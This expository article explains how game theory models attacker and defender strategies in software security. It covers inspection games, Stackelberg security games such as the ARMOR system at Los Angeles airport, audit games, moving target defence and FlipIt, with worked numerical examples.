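# Game theory in software security: how attacker and defender strategies are modelled

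## The parts of a security game

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Its modern form dates from a 1944 book by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It suits software security because attackers adapt to defences. An intruder who learns that a company guards its mail server will try the payroll system, whereas a disk fails at the same rate whether or not its owner keeps a spare. *Information Security Games* (Galinkin, 2021) traces the use of game theory on information systems back to work by Paul Syverson. Researchers have since used it to study how often to inspect a system, when to release a patch, how much to spend on defence and how to write rules for online exchanges that give participants no reason to cheat.

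### Software and its flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to break its security. Suppose a program sets aside memory for a 64-character name but never checks the name's length. A longer name spills into neighbouring memory, where the program keeps its own working data, and an attacker who chooses the extra characters carefully can make the computer run the attacker's instructions. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability, in this case the overlong name and the script that sends it. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, such as adding a length check. A patch only protects users who install it, so a flaw can stay usable on many machines long after the maker has repaired it.

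Official definitions of a vulnerability are broader. NIST, the US standards institute, also includes weaknesses in an organisation's procedures and internal controls, but the models that follow mostly deal with code.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no patch when someone finds or uses it. In Google's yearly review, *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. According to The Record's report on the review, Google counts only flaws that attackers used before a patch was public, so the total leaves out flaws that somebody found but kept in reserve, as well as attacks that nobody noticed. NIST defines a *zero day attack* by whether the flaw was previously unknown, so an attack on a flaw that the maker knows about but has not fixed meets Google's definition but not NIST's.

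A protocol is a fixed set of rules by which computers or people exchange messages. For example, a browser and a bank's server follow one to agree on a secret key before exchanging account details. *Rational Protocol Design* (Garay, Katz and colleagues, 2013) treats a protocol as the code that the honest participants run. Dishonest participants can run whatever they like, which causes most of the difficulty of protocol design.

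### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and payoffs. A security game has at least an attacker and a defender. A strategy is a full plan for what a player will do in every situation that might arise. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, net of costs. When outcomes depend on chance, players weight each payoff by its probability. For example, an exploit with a payoff of 10 half the time and −4 the other half has an expected payoff of 3. A rational attacker picks the available action with the highest expected payoff.

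Whoever builds the model chooses the payoffs, which is a weakness. Galinkin observes that defenders rarely know what an attacker wants, so the attacker's payoffs are hard to specify.

Players also differ in what they know. A game has complete information if every player knows the others' options and payoffs, and perfect information if every player knows everything that has happened so far. For example, a defender may know that an intruder wants the customer records but not which machines the intruder already controls. That game has complete but imperfect information. Most of the security papers in Galinkin's survey assume imperfect information, but they differ on whether the defender knows the attacker's aims.

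A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against what the opponents are doing. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing its own alone. Some games have no equilibrium in fixed choices, and players may then need a mixed strategy, which is a random choice among options with set probabilities. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. *Cryptography and Game Theory*, by Dodis and Rabin, starts from this result to compare the two fields.

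In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Suppose a defender can watch one of two servers and an attacker can attack one. The data on the first server are worth 3 and the data on the second are worth 1. An attack on a watched server fails, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. If the defender always watches the first server, the attacker can attack the second and gain 1. If the defender instead watches the first server on three days in four, chosen at random, an attack on it succeeds a quarter of the time and an attack on the second succeeds three-quarters of the time, so either gains 0.75 on average. Any other split would let the attacker expect more than 0.75. This split is the defender's minimax strategy, which makes the defender's worst expected loss as small as possible. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that in two-player zero-sum games with finitely many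 options, the players' minimax strategies form a Nash equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the attacker attacks the first server only one day in four, because the defender is usually watching it.

Real attacks are seldom zero-sum. A gang that encrypts a hospital's files for ransom may earn a small part of what the hospital loses. In such cases, minimax and equilibrium strategies can differ, as they do in the following game.

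### An inspection game with numbers

Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, trace the study of these games to arms-control problems of the 1960s. The software version needs only two players, a company and an intruder. Each day the company either searches a server's logs thoroughly or leaves them unread. A search takes staff time worth 1 and, if an intruder has got in, prevents a loss of 20. The intruder gains 10 from an unseen break-in and loses 40 if a search exposes it, through a wasted exploit, lost access or perhaps arrest. An intruder who stays away gets 0.

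| | Company searches | Company does not search |
|---|---|---|
| **Intruder breaks in** | intruder −40, company −1 | intruder +10, company −20 |
| **Intruder stays away** | intruder 0, company −1 | intruder 0, company 0 |

No pair of fixed choices by the company and the intruder lasts. If the company searches every day, the intruder stays away. Searching is then wasted effort, so the company stops, the intruder returns, and the company has reason to search again. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, compare the situation to a penalty kick, in which the goalkeeper wants to dive to the side the kicker chooses and the kicker wants to shoot to the other side.

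So both sides must randomise. A player will do that only when its two options are equally good, since otherwise it would take the better one every time. This condition fixes the probabilities. Write *q* for the chance that the company searches. A break-in is then worth

10(1 − *q*) − 40*q* = 10 − 50*q*

to the intruder, and staying away is worth 0. The two are equal when *q* = 10/50, or 20%. Now write *a* for the chance that the intruder breaks in. A search costs the company 1 whatever happens, and not searching costs it 20*a* on average. These are equal when *a* = 1/20, or 5%.

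At those rates the intruder expects to gain nothing. The company loses an average of 1 a day: 0.2 on searches and 0.8 from the 4% of days when an intruder gets in and nobody searches. The 5% can describe one intruder who attacks at random on 5% of days, or a crowd of potential intruders of whom one in twenty attacks. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) applies the second reading to criminals in general.

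### Why a heavier penalty changes the wrong number

Each side's rate depends only on the other side's payoffs. The search rate, 10/50, is the intruder's gain divided by the drop from +10 to −40 when a search exposes the break-in. The attack rate, 1/20, is the company's search cost divided by the loss that searching avoids.

If a new law raises the intruder's loss from 40 to 90, the company at first still searches 20% of the time. A break-in is then worth 10 − 100 × 0.2 = −10 to the intruder, so intruders stay away. Because searches still cost 1 each but now find nothing, the company cuts them back. Once the search rate drops below 10/100, or 10%, breaking in becomes profitable again. The new equilibrium has half as many searches and the same 5% attack rate. The company spends 0.1 a day on searches and loses 0.9 to undetected break-ins, which now happen on 4.5% of days instead of 4%, so its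 total loss is still 1. Cheaper searches would have helped the company more. At a cost of 0.5 each, the attack rate falls to 2.5%.

The political scientist George Tsebelis drew this conclusion about crime in general around 1990, against the economist Gary Becker, whose model of crime had taken the chance of detection as given. Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, sets out several conditions the conclusion needs. Both sides must face all-or-nothing choices. When Jack Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen let criminals and police choose *how much* crime and *how much* enforcement, penalties mattered again. The police must also be unable to announce a policy and stick to it, and the enforcer must gain nothing from the penalty. This last condition can easily fail for the company. If it collects 5 in damages from each intruder it catches, a successful search is worth 25 and the attack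 rate is 1/25, or 4%. If the damages double to 10, the rate falls to 1/30, about 3.3%.

Rauhut and Junker tested the prediction on 196 people in a Leipzig laboratory. Over 30 rounds, some could steal from one another and others could pay to check on them. The penalty was low in one half of the rounds and high in the other. In equilibrium, thieves would steal half the time under either penalty, while inspectors would check 83% of the time under the low penalty and 20% under the high one. Inspectors checked less under the high penalty, but the drop was smaller than predicted. Theft also fell, and the penalty affected theft more than it affected checking. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people only partly work out their opponents' reasoning. Volunteers playing for a few euros are very different from professional intruders, so the experiment is better evidence against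 the exact equilibrium than about people who break into servers.

Ishikawa and Fontanari reach a similar result by theory alone. In their simulations, people copy whoever is doing better, and because the population is limited in size, chance eventually eliminates one of the behaviours. Crime is more likely to be the one eliminated when penalties are very large or, oddly, barely larger than the gain from crime. Middling penalties work worst. Where inspectors are extremely rare compared with citizens, the size of the penalty again stops mattering. Enforcers also do not always behave as Tsebelis supposed. In *Opening the Black Box* (2026), Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach report a differently designed experiment in which enforcers monitored more, not less, when someone had deliberately chosen a higher sanction. A heavier penalty therefore gives the defender a reason to inspect less often but does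 not guarantee that they will. A defender who does inspect less loses some or all of the deterrence.

### Worst-case and rational attackers

All of this assumes an intruder who calculates its payoffs. Cryptographers traditionally don't assume this. They specify the attacker's powers, such as how many participants it may control and how much computing it may do, and require the protocol to hold against everything the attacker could do with them. This worst-case attacker does the most harmful thing within its powers, whatever its motives. Dodis and Rabin explain that cryptography treats participants as either totally honest or malicious, without giving reasons for either, while game theory assumes that all players pursue their own payoffs and know that the others do too.

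The two camps would give the company with the server logs different advice. If the company searches 20% of the time against an intruder who breaks in every day regardless of the penalty, it loses an average of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 20 = 16.2 a day. Searching every day is its minimax strategy, which caps the loss at 1. The company also loses an average of 1 a day at equilibrium, so randomising saves it nothing against a rational intruder and loses it far more against one who ignores the odds. The company benefits from the intruder's rationality only if it can commit to a search rate in advance and let the intruder see it.

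A task that no protocol can achieve against a worst-case attacker may be achievable against a rational one. In *Byzantine Agreement with a Rational Adversary*, Groce, Katz and colleagues study a group of computers that each start with a 0 or a 1. The honest ones must all finish on the same value, and if they all started with the same value, they must finish on that one. No protocol can guarantee this against a worst-case attacker who controls half the computers or more. But a simple rule works if the attacker prefers disagreement to agreement on 1, and agreement on 1 to agreement on 0, provided that everyone hears the same broadcasts. Each computer broadcasts its value, and everyone adopts that value if they all match and 0 if they don't. The honest computers never disagree, and an attacker who causes a mismatch gets agreement on 0, the outcome it likes least.

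If the attacker prefers 0, it can break the protocol by controlling only one computer. When all the honest computers hold a 1, that computer announces a 0 and leads the whole group to the wrong answer. A protocol that is secure only against a rational attacker therefore depends on guessing correctly what the attacker wants. Groce and colleagues prove that perfect security against a worst-case attacker also holds against rational attackers, whatever their preferences, so the traditional guarantee is stronger.

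Garay and colleagues report the criticism that worst-case definitions are too pessimistic, leading designers to defend against very unlikely attacks and sometimes to give up on tasks that a defender could manage against anyone who attacks only when it is worthwhile. Most of their own results on rational attackers require only limits on how much the attacker values each kind of breach, not exact values.

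### Forms of play

The log search is a simultaneous game, in which each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. In a stochastic game, the same players meet repeatedly while the state of the system changes, partly by chance and partly through their moves. For example, an intruder who has captured one machine can use it to attack others. In a Bayesian game, a player does not know which type of opponent it faces, such as a bored teenager or an intelligence agency, and assigns a probability to each type. In a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other observes the commitment before responding. For example, an attacker may study a published protocol before deciding how to break it.

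## Committing in advance to a randomised defence

The company with the server logs loses 1 a day at equilibrium because it cannot promise to keep searching once intruders stay away. Suppose it makes that promise binding by paying an outside firm to search on a randomly chosen 21% of days and publishing the contract. A break-in then has an expected value of 10 − 50 × 0.21 = −0.5 to an intruder, so intruders stay away. The company's only loss is the average of 0.21 a day it spends on searches.

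With the contract, a heavier penalty also helps the company. If an intruder loses 90 instead of 40 when exposed, any search rate above 10% keeps intruders out, and the company's total loss falls to just over 0.1 a day. Without the contract, the same change left that loss at 1.

The contract makes the company the leader in a Stackelberg game. The intruder knows that the company searches on 21% of days but not which days. At exactly 20%, the intruder would be indifferent between breaking in and staying away. The usual solution, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, breaks such ties by assuming that an indifferent attacker does whatever suits the defender best. The defender can usually get almost the same result without this assumption by moving its probabilities slightly, as the company does by searching on 21% of days.

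Under the opposite rule, an indifferent intruder always breaks in, and the company has no best search rate. It loses 16.2 a day at a rate of 20%, 0.21 at 21% and 0.201 at 20.1%. Above 20%, the loss keeps falling as the rate gets closer to 20%, but it jumps at 20% itself. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) gives a complete example of the same problem for a defender who places detectors in a network.

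### Two servers and one scanner

Most defenders have several things to protect and too few people or machines to protect them all. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, set out the usual model. There is a list of targets and a smaller number of resources, such as guards or scanners, which the defender assigns at random. The chance that a target has protection on a given day is its coverage probability. Each target has four payoffs, one for each player if the attack meets a defence and one for each if it doesn't. The attacker's expected payoff from a target with coverage *c* is

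*c* × (payoff if covered) + (1 − *c*) × (payoff if uncovered).

The model assumes only that covering a target helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The game need not be zero-sum.

Suppose a company has one scanner and two servers. If the attacker targets the server that the scanner is monitoring, the attack fails and both sides get 0. Otherwise the payoffs are as follows.

| | Records server | Mail server |
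|---|---|---|
| **Attacker gains** | 6 | 2 |
| **Company loses** | 8 | 4 |

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published the standard way to solve such games in 2006. For each possible attack, the defender finds the best coverage that would still lead the attacker to choose that attack. Each of these problems is a linear programme, which maximises a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums, and computers can solve it quickly. The defender then uses the best of the resulting coverages.

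Let *c* be the share of days on which the scanner watches the records server. An attack on that server is worth 6(1 − *c*) to the attacker and an attack on the mail server is worth 2*c*, so the attacker prefers the records server if *c* is at most 75%. The company then loses 8(1 − *c*), which is smallest at 75%, with a loss of 2. If *c* is at least 75%, the attacker prefers the mail server. The company then loses 4*c*, which is also smallest at 75%, but with a loss of 3. The company chooses the solution with the smaller loss and watches the records server 75% of the time and the mail server 25% of the time. Either attack is then worth 1.5 to the attacker, and no other split holds the attacker to less.

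The loss of 2 depends on the tie-breaking rule, since the attacker could just as well choose the mail server, and the company would then lose 3. If the company lowers the coverage of the records server to 74%, the records server is worth 1.56 to the attacker and the mail server 1.48. The attacker then prefers the records server, and the company loses 2.08. In *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, Conitzer and Korzhyk later showed how to merge the separate programmes into one.

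A wrong payoff estimate can lead the defender to choose the wrong coverage. Suppose the mail server is really worth 4 to the attacker, perhaps because old messages contain passwords. With the same coverage, the attacker targets the mail server and gains an average of 4 × 0.75 = 3. With the right figure, the company would have covered the mail server 40% of the time and the other server 60%, limiting the attacker's average gain to 2.4.

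A company that is unsure how much the mail server is worth to the attacker can assign a probability to each possible value, which makes the game Bayesian. With the 75–25 split, the company loses 2 if the server is worth 2 to the attacker and 3 if it is worth 4. With the 60–40 split, it loses 3.2 and 2.4 respectively. The 75–25 split is better until the probability of the higher value passes two-thirds, when the best defence jumps to 60–40. Small errors in the probabilities usually don't affect the choice of defence, but an error that moves the estimate across this threshold changes the whole schedule.

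### When the order of moves makes no difference

Defenders often don't know whether the attacker is watching them. If the attacker can't observe how the company covers its two servers, the game becomes simultaneous. In its Nash equilibrium, the company still covers the servers 75% and 25% of the time, but the attacker now chooses the records server on one day in three, and the company loses 2.67 on average instead of 2.

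Korzhyk and colleagues proved that every strong Stackelberg defence is also a Nash equilibrium defence in a large class of games. In these games, a resource that can cover a set of targets together, such as the machines on one part of a network, can also cover any smaller part of that set. The defender can then compute the Stackelberg defence without knowing whether anyone is watching. The log-search game falls outside this class because each search costs the company money even when nobody attacks.

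Their counterexample has four targets and a single guard, who must cover either targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together. The attacker never wants to attack targets 3 or 4. The defender barely minds an attack on target 1 but does mind one on target 2. If the players move simultaneously, the guard always covers targets 1 and 2, because the attacker has no interest in the others. The attacker then chooses target 2, and the defender's payoff is −2. A defender who can commit in advance instead covers targets 3 and 4 half the time, even though nobody will attack them. This makes target 1 attractive enough that the attacker chooses it, and the defender's payoff is 9.5.

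Police dogs at an airport meet the condition, because each dog covers one terminal at a time. US air marshals don't, because they must fly tours that bring them back to where they started. Even so, when Korzhyk and colleagues generated games at random, a Stackelberg defence was almost always a Nash defence too. The two differed much more often when the attacker could hit several targets at once. That is a serious limitation for software, where an intruder can run the same exploit against thousands of machines.

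### Los Angeles airport

Before August 2007, the police at Los Angeles International Airport ran one vehicle checkpoint a day. It stayed at one site all day, and the site changed from day to day in a fixed, repeating order. That August they began to schedule checkpoints with ARMOR, a program from the University of Southern California that solves Bayesian Stackelberg games. In November they also began to use it to schedule bomb-sniffing dogs.

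*Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR, a system the team built to schedule police checkpoints. Payoffs depend on the damage an attack by a given road or terminal would do, the chance of catching the attacker there, and the type of attacker. Heavy traffic lowers the chance of a catch. The payoffs are not zero-sum, because an attacker may welcome the publicity even if caught. ARMOR computes the best probabilities and then draws a schedule from them. With two teams and three possible sites, of which A and B matter most, it might choose A and B 70% of the time and each of the other pairs 15% of the time. Officers can force or forbid a checkpoint, and the program warns them if the change departs far from the computed strategy.

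Computing time was the main technical difficulty. The largest game with the dogs had 784 possible police assignments and eight possible attacks for each type of attacker. The police wanted to model at least four types, and four types have 8⁴ = 4,096 possible combinations of attacks. The method that solves one programme per combination could not handle more than two types in 20 minutes. The solver in ARMOR treats each type separately and solved the game with four types in under 80 seconds.

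Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR's schedules with a policy that gives every terminal the same probability. On one Friday, the police had an expected payoff of 1.37 with three dog units scheduled by ARMOR, and −1.47 with six units under equal probabilities. The comparison uses the payoffs that ARMOR optimises and assumes that the attacker responds as the model predicts, so ARMOR could not have done worse with the same number of units. The result shows how much the weighting helps if the model is right, but it doesn't test the model.

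In *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (2010), Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, some of whom had worked on ARMOR, looked for other evidence. They quadrupled the police's losses from successful attacks in the model and found almost the same schedules. They also let attackers who were indifferent between targets choose at random, or choose whatever was worst for the police, and the resulting payoffs hardly changed. But they warn that arbitrary changes to the model's payoffs can change the best schedule arbitrarily.

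In laboratory games, volunteers who knew the payoffs tried to steal gold from pirates who guarded it on a randomised schedule. ARMOR's schedules did better than schedules with equal probabilities in every version, whether the volunteers saw the pirates' strategy perfectly or not at all, even though people often depart from the response the model predicts.

The evidence from the airport is thinner. In January 2009, seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints turned up firearms and led to five arrests. Taylor and colleagues had no comparable figures for the period before ARMOR, because the police treated arrest statistics as sensitive. A larger budget had also paid for several checkpoints a day instead of one, so even a clear rise in arrests would not have shown the effect of the scheduling alone. Nobody measured deterrence, since that requires knowing how many attacks people planned and then abandoned.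 Police officials praised the system, and in practice officers did not change its schedules.

Taylor and colleagues note that computer intrusion should be easier to study than terrorism because attacks are frequent, companies hold data about them, and a defender can try several strategies on live traffic. Yet Collins, Xu and Brown reviewed 80 papers in *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024) and concluded that practitioners hardly use game theory to defend computers. They attribute this to the models' need for exact information about attackers.

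### Placing intrusion detectors

An intrusion detection system scans network traffic or a machine's records for signs of attack. Running detectors everywhere would take a lot of resources, because a detector on the network uses bandwidth and one on a machine uses its memory and processor time. The defender therefore has to choose where to run them, just as the airport police have to choose where to send their dogs.

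The four payoffs can also account for attacks that a detector misses. Suppose the scanner on the two servers catches only 80% of the attacks on the server that it watches. The attacker then expects 6(1 − 0.8*c*) from the records server and 2(0.2 + 0.8*c*) from the mail server. Both equal 1.8 when *c* is 87.5%. The less reliable scanner should spend more of its time on the valuable server.

An intruder who gets into one machine on a network can go on to others, so a single split of the detectors is not enough. *Markov Game Modeling of Moving Target Defense for Strategic Detection of Threats* (2018) divides a cloud provider's network into parts and treats each part as a state of a stochastic game. In each state the provider chooses which detectors to run and the intruder chooses which vulnerability to exploit. The payoffs come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public standard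 that rates the severity of flaws from 0 to 10. Because the provider chooses a strategy for each part, the detectors don't slow one customer's machines much more than another's. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games* (2020), the defender faces the same problem and improves its strategy through repeated play in a simulator.

Finding the exact best placement soon becomes impractical as networks grow. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* proves that the general problem with a hidden random placement is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. On networks small enough to solve exactly, its approximate method for randomised placements came within 0.5% of the defender's best payoff on average. This comparison measures how well the method solves the model and involves no real intrusions.

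### Audits and fines

Intruders are often insiders. A hospital employee who can open any patient's record may look up a celebrity or a neighbour, and the hospital can check only some of these lookups. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) adds a punishment level to the security game to cover such cases. The hospital commits to the probability of checking each record and to a fine for anyone it catches. High fines make employees fearful and less productive, so the model reduces the hospital's payoff in proportion to the fine, even if the hospital catches no one.

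The hospital publishes its audit policy, and the policy must work even though employees know it. Blocki and colleagues compare this to the cryptographic principle that a system should stay secure when everyone knows its design.

Reusing the numbers from the two-server example shows why the fine is hard to choose. Suppose the celebrity's record is worth 6 to the employee and the neighbour's is worth 2. If an outsider discovers the snooping, the hospital loses 8 for the celebrity's record or 4 for the neighbour's. One auditor checks one record at a time. With no fine, the hospital checks the celebrity's record 75% of the time and loses 2 on average, as in the server example.

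A fine of 2 makes things worse for the hospital. It deters snooping most on the record that the hospital checks most often, so it pushes the employee towards the neighbour's record. The hospital's best option is now to check the celebrity's record 66.7% of the time, and it loses 2.67 plus the cost of the fine. But if the fine reaches √12, or about 3.46, neither record is worth the risk and the employee stops snooping. The hospital then loses only the cost of the fine. If each unit of fine costs 0.3, the total is 1.04, which is less than the hospital loses with no fine. If each unit costs 0.6, the total is 2.08, and the hospital is better off with no fine.

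As the fine increases, the hospital's loss therefore rises, then falls a little, then drops sharply. A computer that tries a few fines and moves in whichever direction lowers the loss can settle on the wrong one. Blocki and colleagues give an algorithm that avoids this problem and finds an answer as close to the best as the user wants. The answer can't always be exact because the best fine may have endless decimals, as √12 does.

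*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several auditors and lets each target have its own punishment. In the hospital example, a fine of 2 for the neighbour's record alone lets the auditor check the celebrity's record 80% of the time, which reduces the loss to 1.6 plus the cost of the fine. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives audit policies that still work if cheaters who are indifferent between options choose the one worst for the auditor. It leaves open the case where audits make mistakes, which is normal in intrusion detection.

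### Moving target defence

A moving target defence changes the system itself, whereas moving detectors and auditors around leaves the system the same and gives an attacker time to study it. For example, a company can keep several versions of a website that look the same to customers but run on different software, and switch between them at random. A flaw that the attacker finds in one version may be useless by the time the exploit is ready.

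Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Moving Target Defense for Web Applications using Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, built four versions of a web application by combining two programming languages, PHP and Python, with two databases, MySQL and PostgreSQL. They asked how often each version should run. In their model, the defender is the leader and commits to a probability of running each version. The attacker learns the probabilities by watching the site and picks the exploit with the highest expected payoff.

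The payoffs come from a public list of known vulnerabilities. The defender's loss from an exploit is the flaw's CVSS impact score. The attacker's gain is the flaw's base score, which combines impact with ease of exploitation. The attacker is a novice (15% likely), a database specialist (35%) or a generalist (50%). Each type can use the flaws in the technologies it knows, up to a limit that depends on its skill.

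The limit on novices appears to be backwards. Sengupta and colleagues treat a high exploitability score as a sign that a flaw is hard to exploit, so they allow novices only low-scoring flaws. But the formula they use gives a higher score to a flaw that anyone can exploit over the internet than to one that requires physical access to the machine. Novices in the model can therefore exploit the harder flaws but not the easier ones, so the exact results deserve some caution.

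Running each version a quarter of the time gives the defender an expected payoff of −5, while the Stackelberg strategy gives −3.25. The Stackelberg strategy never uses the two MySQL versions, which have the most damaging flaws, and splits its time equally between the other two. Including the MySQL versions for variety lowers the defender's payoff.

The system's administrators rated the cost of each switch from 0 to 10. Changing the language costs 2, changing the database costs 5 or 6, and changing both costs 9 or 10. If the defender draws each version independently, the average switching cost per round is 4.25 with equal probabilities and 1 with the Stackelberg strategy. The Stackelberg strategy, which is also the safest, happens to have a low switching cost in this case because it never has to copy the data to a different database.

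Sengupta and colleagues raised the cost of switching between the two PostgreSQL versions from 2 to 10 to test what happens when security and cost conflict. Their solver subtracts the switching cost, multiplied by a weight, from the defender's security payoff. With a weight of 0.3 or less, its solution still used the two PostgreSQL versions. From 0.4 to 1.2, it used all four versions equally. Near 2, security no longer affected the solution, which alternated between the two MySQL versions. Each business has to choose its own weight, based on how much it minds disruption compared with a breach.

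The model can also help defenders decide which flaw to repair first. Sengupta and colleagues removed each of the 287 flaws in turn and solved the game again to see which removal helped most. This took about three minutes. Finding the best pair to remove meant solving 41,041 games and took seven hours. Finding the best three would have taken too long, and adding a third flaw to the best pair may not give the right answer, because the best three need not include that pair.

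The probabilities of the three types are guesses, so Sengupta and colleagues varied each by up to 100% in either direction. Errors about the specialist or the generalist did not make the defence worse, because those attackers would use the same exploits, but underestimating the novice did. Across all the variations, the Stackelberg strategy lost far less than choosing every configuration with equal probability. These results don't show that the scores are accurate. CVSS rates how much damage a flaw can do in general, whereas a thief who wants card numbers cares about one kind of damage in one system. The model also ignores zero-days, because its list contains only published flaws.

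Viswanathan, Bose and Paruchuri (2022), in *Moving Target Defense under Uncertainty for Web Applications*, argue that most such models assume an unrealistic knowledge of the attackers. In their method, the defender starts with no such knowledge. After each round it uses its loss to update an estimate for the version that was running. It then usually picks the version with the best estimate after switching costs, with some random variation. In simulations with artificial applications and flaws from the public list, this did about as well as the method of Sengupta and colleagues, which was given every flaw and payoff. It also beat other learning methods by 71% or more against an attacker who always made the best response.

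The learning method doesn't require the defender to know about the attacker, but it does require the defender to know the damage. The defender has to suffer attacks to learn from them, and it has to notice each one. If an intruder copied a database without leaving a trace, a weak version would look safe and the defender would run it more often.

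## Hidden takeovers and decoys

FlipIt is a game about break-ins that the defender doesn't notice. Laszka, Horvath and colleagues (2014) note in *FlipThem* that most of FlipIt's inventors worked at RSA, a security company that had suffered a targeted break-in in 2011.

### The rules of FlipIt

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) describes a game in which two players compete for one resource, such as a server, a password or a secret key. Either player can seize it at any moment, but each move lowers that player's payoff. The attacker moves by breaking in, and the defender by reinstalling the server's software or changing the password. Neither sees the other's moves. A player finds out who held the resource only by moving, and a player who already held it has wasted the move.

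A player's payoff is the share of time it holds the resource minus the average cost of its moves per unit of time. Costs are measured in units of time, so if time is in days, a move with a cost of 2 cancels out the benefit of two days of control.

The simplest strategy is to move at regular intervals, starting at a random time. The random start matters because an opponent who knew the exact times could move right after each one and hold the resource almost permanently.

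Suppose the defender moves *d* times a day at a cost of *k*₀, and the attacker moves *a* times a day at a cost of *k*₁. If the defender moves at least as often as the attacker, 1/*d* days pass between two defender moves, and the attacker moves in that gap with probability *a*/*d*. Its move is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap, so it then holds the resource for half the gap on average. Its share of the time is therefore *a*/(2*d*), and the payoffs are

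defender: 1 − *a*/(2*d*) − *k*₀*d*

attacker: *a*/(2*d*) − *k*₁*a* = *a* × (1/(2*d*) − *k*₁)

The bracket in the attacker's payoff depends only on the defender's rate. The attacker should move more often if the bracket is positive and never move if it is negative. The attacker is willing to settle on a rate in between only when the bracket is zero, so in equilibrium *d* = 1/(2*k*₁). The defender should move more often until the extra control is worth no more than the extra cost, which happens when *a*/(2*d*²) = *k*₀. Substituting the value of *d* gives *a* = *k*₀/(2*k*₁²). These are the equilibrium rates when the defender's cost per move is lower than the attacker's.

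For example, suppose rebuilding a server costs the defender 1 and breaking into it costs the attacker 2. The defender rebuilds every four days and the attacker breaks in every eight. The attacker holds the server a quarter of the time and spends 2/8 = 0.25 a day, so its net payoff is zero. The defender holds the server three-quarters of the time and also spends 0.25 a day, so its net payoff is 0.5 a day.

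As in the inspection game, the defender's rate depends only on the attacker's costs. If rebuilding costs half as much, the defender still rebuilds every four days, but the attacker breaks in only every 16 days and the defender's share of the time in control rises to 87.5%. If both sides have the same costs, each holds the server half the time and nets nothing. If the attacker's moves cost less than the defender's, the positions reverse and the defender nets nothing.

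Commitment helps the defender here too. If it commits to rebuilding slightly more often than every four days, attacking at any rate gives the attacker a negative payoff, so a rational attacker gives up. The defender then holds the server all the time and spends just over 0.25 a day on rebuilds, which raises its payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.75.

### When the attacker learns the schedule

So far the attacker has learned nothing during the game. In practice, a thief with a stolen password learns that the owner has changed it when a login fails. An attacker who knows when the defender last moved and how long it waits between moves can strike immediately after each move. In the example, such an attacker gets four days of control for a cost of 2, and the defender holds the server for almost no time. To drive this attacker out, the defender has to rebuild more often than every two days, which reduces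 its payoff to just under 0.5.

If break-ins take too little effort for that to work, the defender can move at unpredictable times. In an exponential schedule, the chance of a move in the next hour is the same however long ago the last one was. Knowing when the defender last moved therefore doesn't help the attacker, and van Dijk and colleagues prove that the attacker's best response is to move at regular intervals.

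The defender does slightly better still if it waits a fixed period after each move before the random waiting time starts. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues report in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy* that when both players' moves cost the same, the added wait raises the defender's payoff from 0.13 under the exponential schedule to 0.15. When the attacker's moves cost four times as much as the defender's, the payoff rises from 0.75 to 0.85. Van Dijk and colleagues left open which random schedule is best.

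### Passwords, keys and servers

Bowers and colleagues apply the game to companies that make their staff change passwords every 90 days. A user who changes a password doesn't find out whether anyone had stolen it. The thief, however, can test whether the old one still works and probably knows the company's policy. If the thief steals each new password straight away, the changes achieve nothing.

In their example, Bowers and colleagues assume that a password change costs $17, one company's average cost for a help-desk call about passwords in 2004. They assume that the thief pays between $4 and $30, the price of a stolen e-mail password on underground markets in 2008, and that the account is worth $2 a day to whoever controls it. They stress that the numbers are only illustrative.

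If a stolen password costs the thief $4, the best exponential schedule changes it every 289 days on average. The thief steals it again every 35 days and nets $1.77 a day, compared with 6 cents for the defender. If it costs $20, a change every ten days on average drives the thief out and leaves the defender with 30 cents a day. Bowers and colleagues conclude that companies should randomise the intervals, but the price of a stolen password matters much more than the schedule. They also suggest requiring a second proof of identity at login, which raises that price. The model treats every change as a full recovery, which is too optimistic if users only add a digit to the old password.

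Key rotation, the regular replacement of cryptographic keys, gives a better result. In one example, a company has 10,000 keys that protect its employees' documents, and each costs $1 to replace. A stolen key costs the company $200 a year but earns the thief only $4. One break-in costs the thief $10,000 and, if nobody notices, yields keys worth $40,000 a year, so it pays for itself after three months. Replacing the keys slightly more often than that costs the company about $4 per key per year and leaves even a thief who knows the schedule with no reason to break in. Replacing them every six months is enough against a thief who can't learn the schedule.

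A company can replace its keys less often if thefts are sometimes detected. Suppose a cloud provider looks after the keys and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing the theft of any one of them. A thief who copies all 10,000 then goes unnoticed only 37% of the time, and the company can wait 248 days between replacements.

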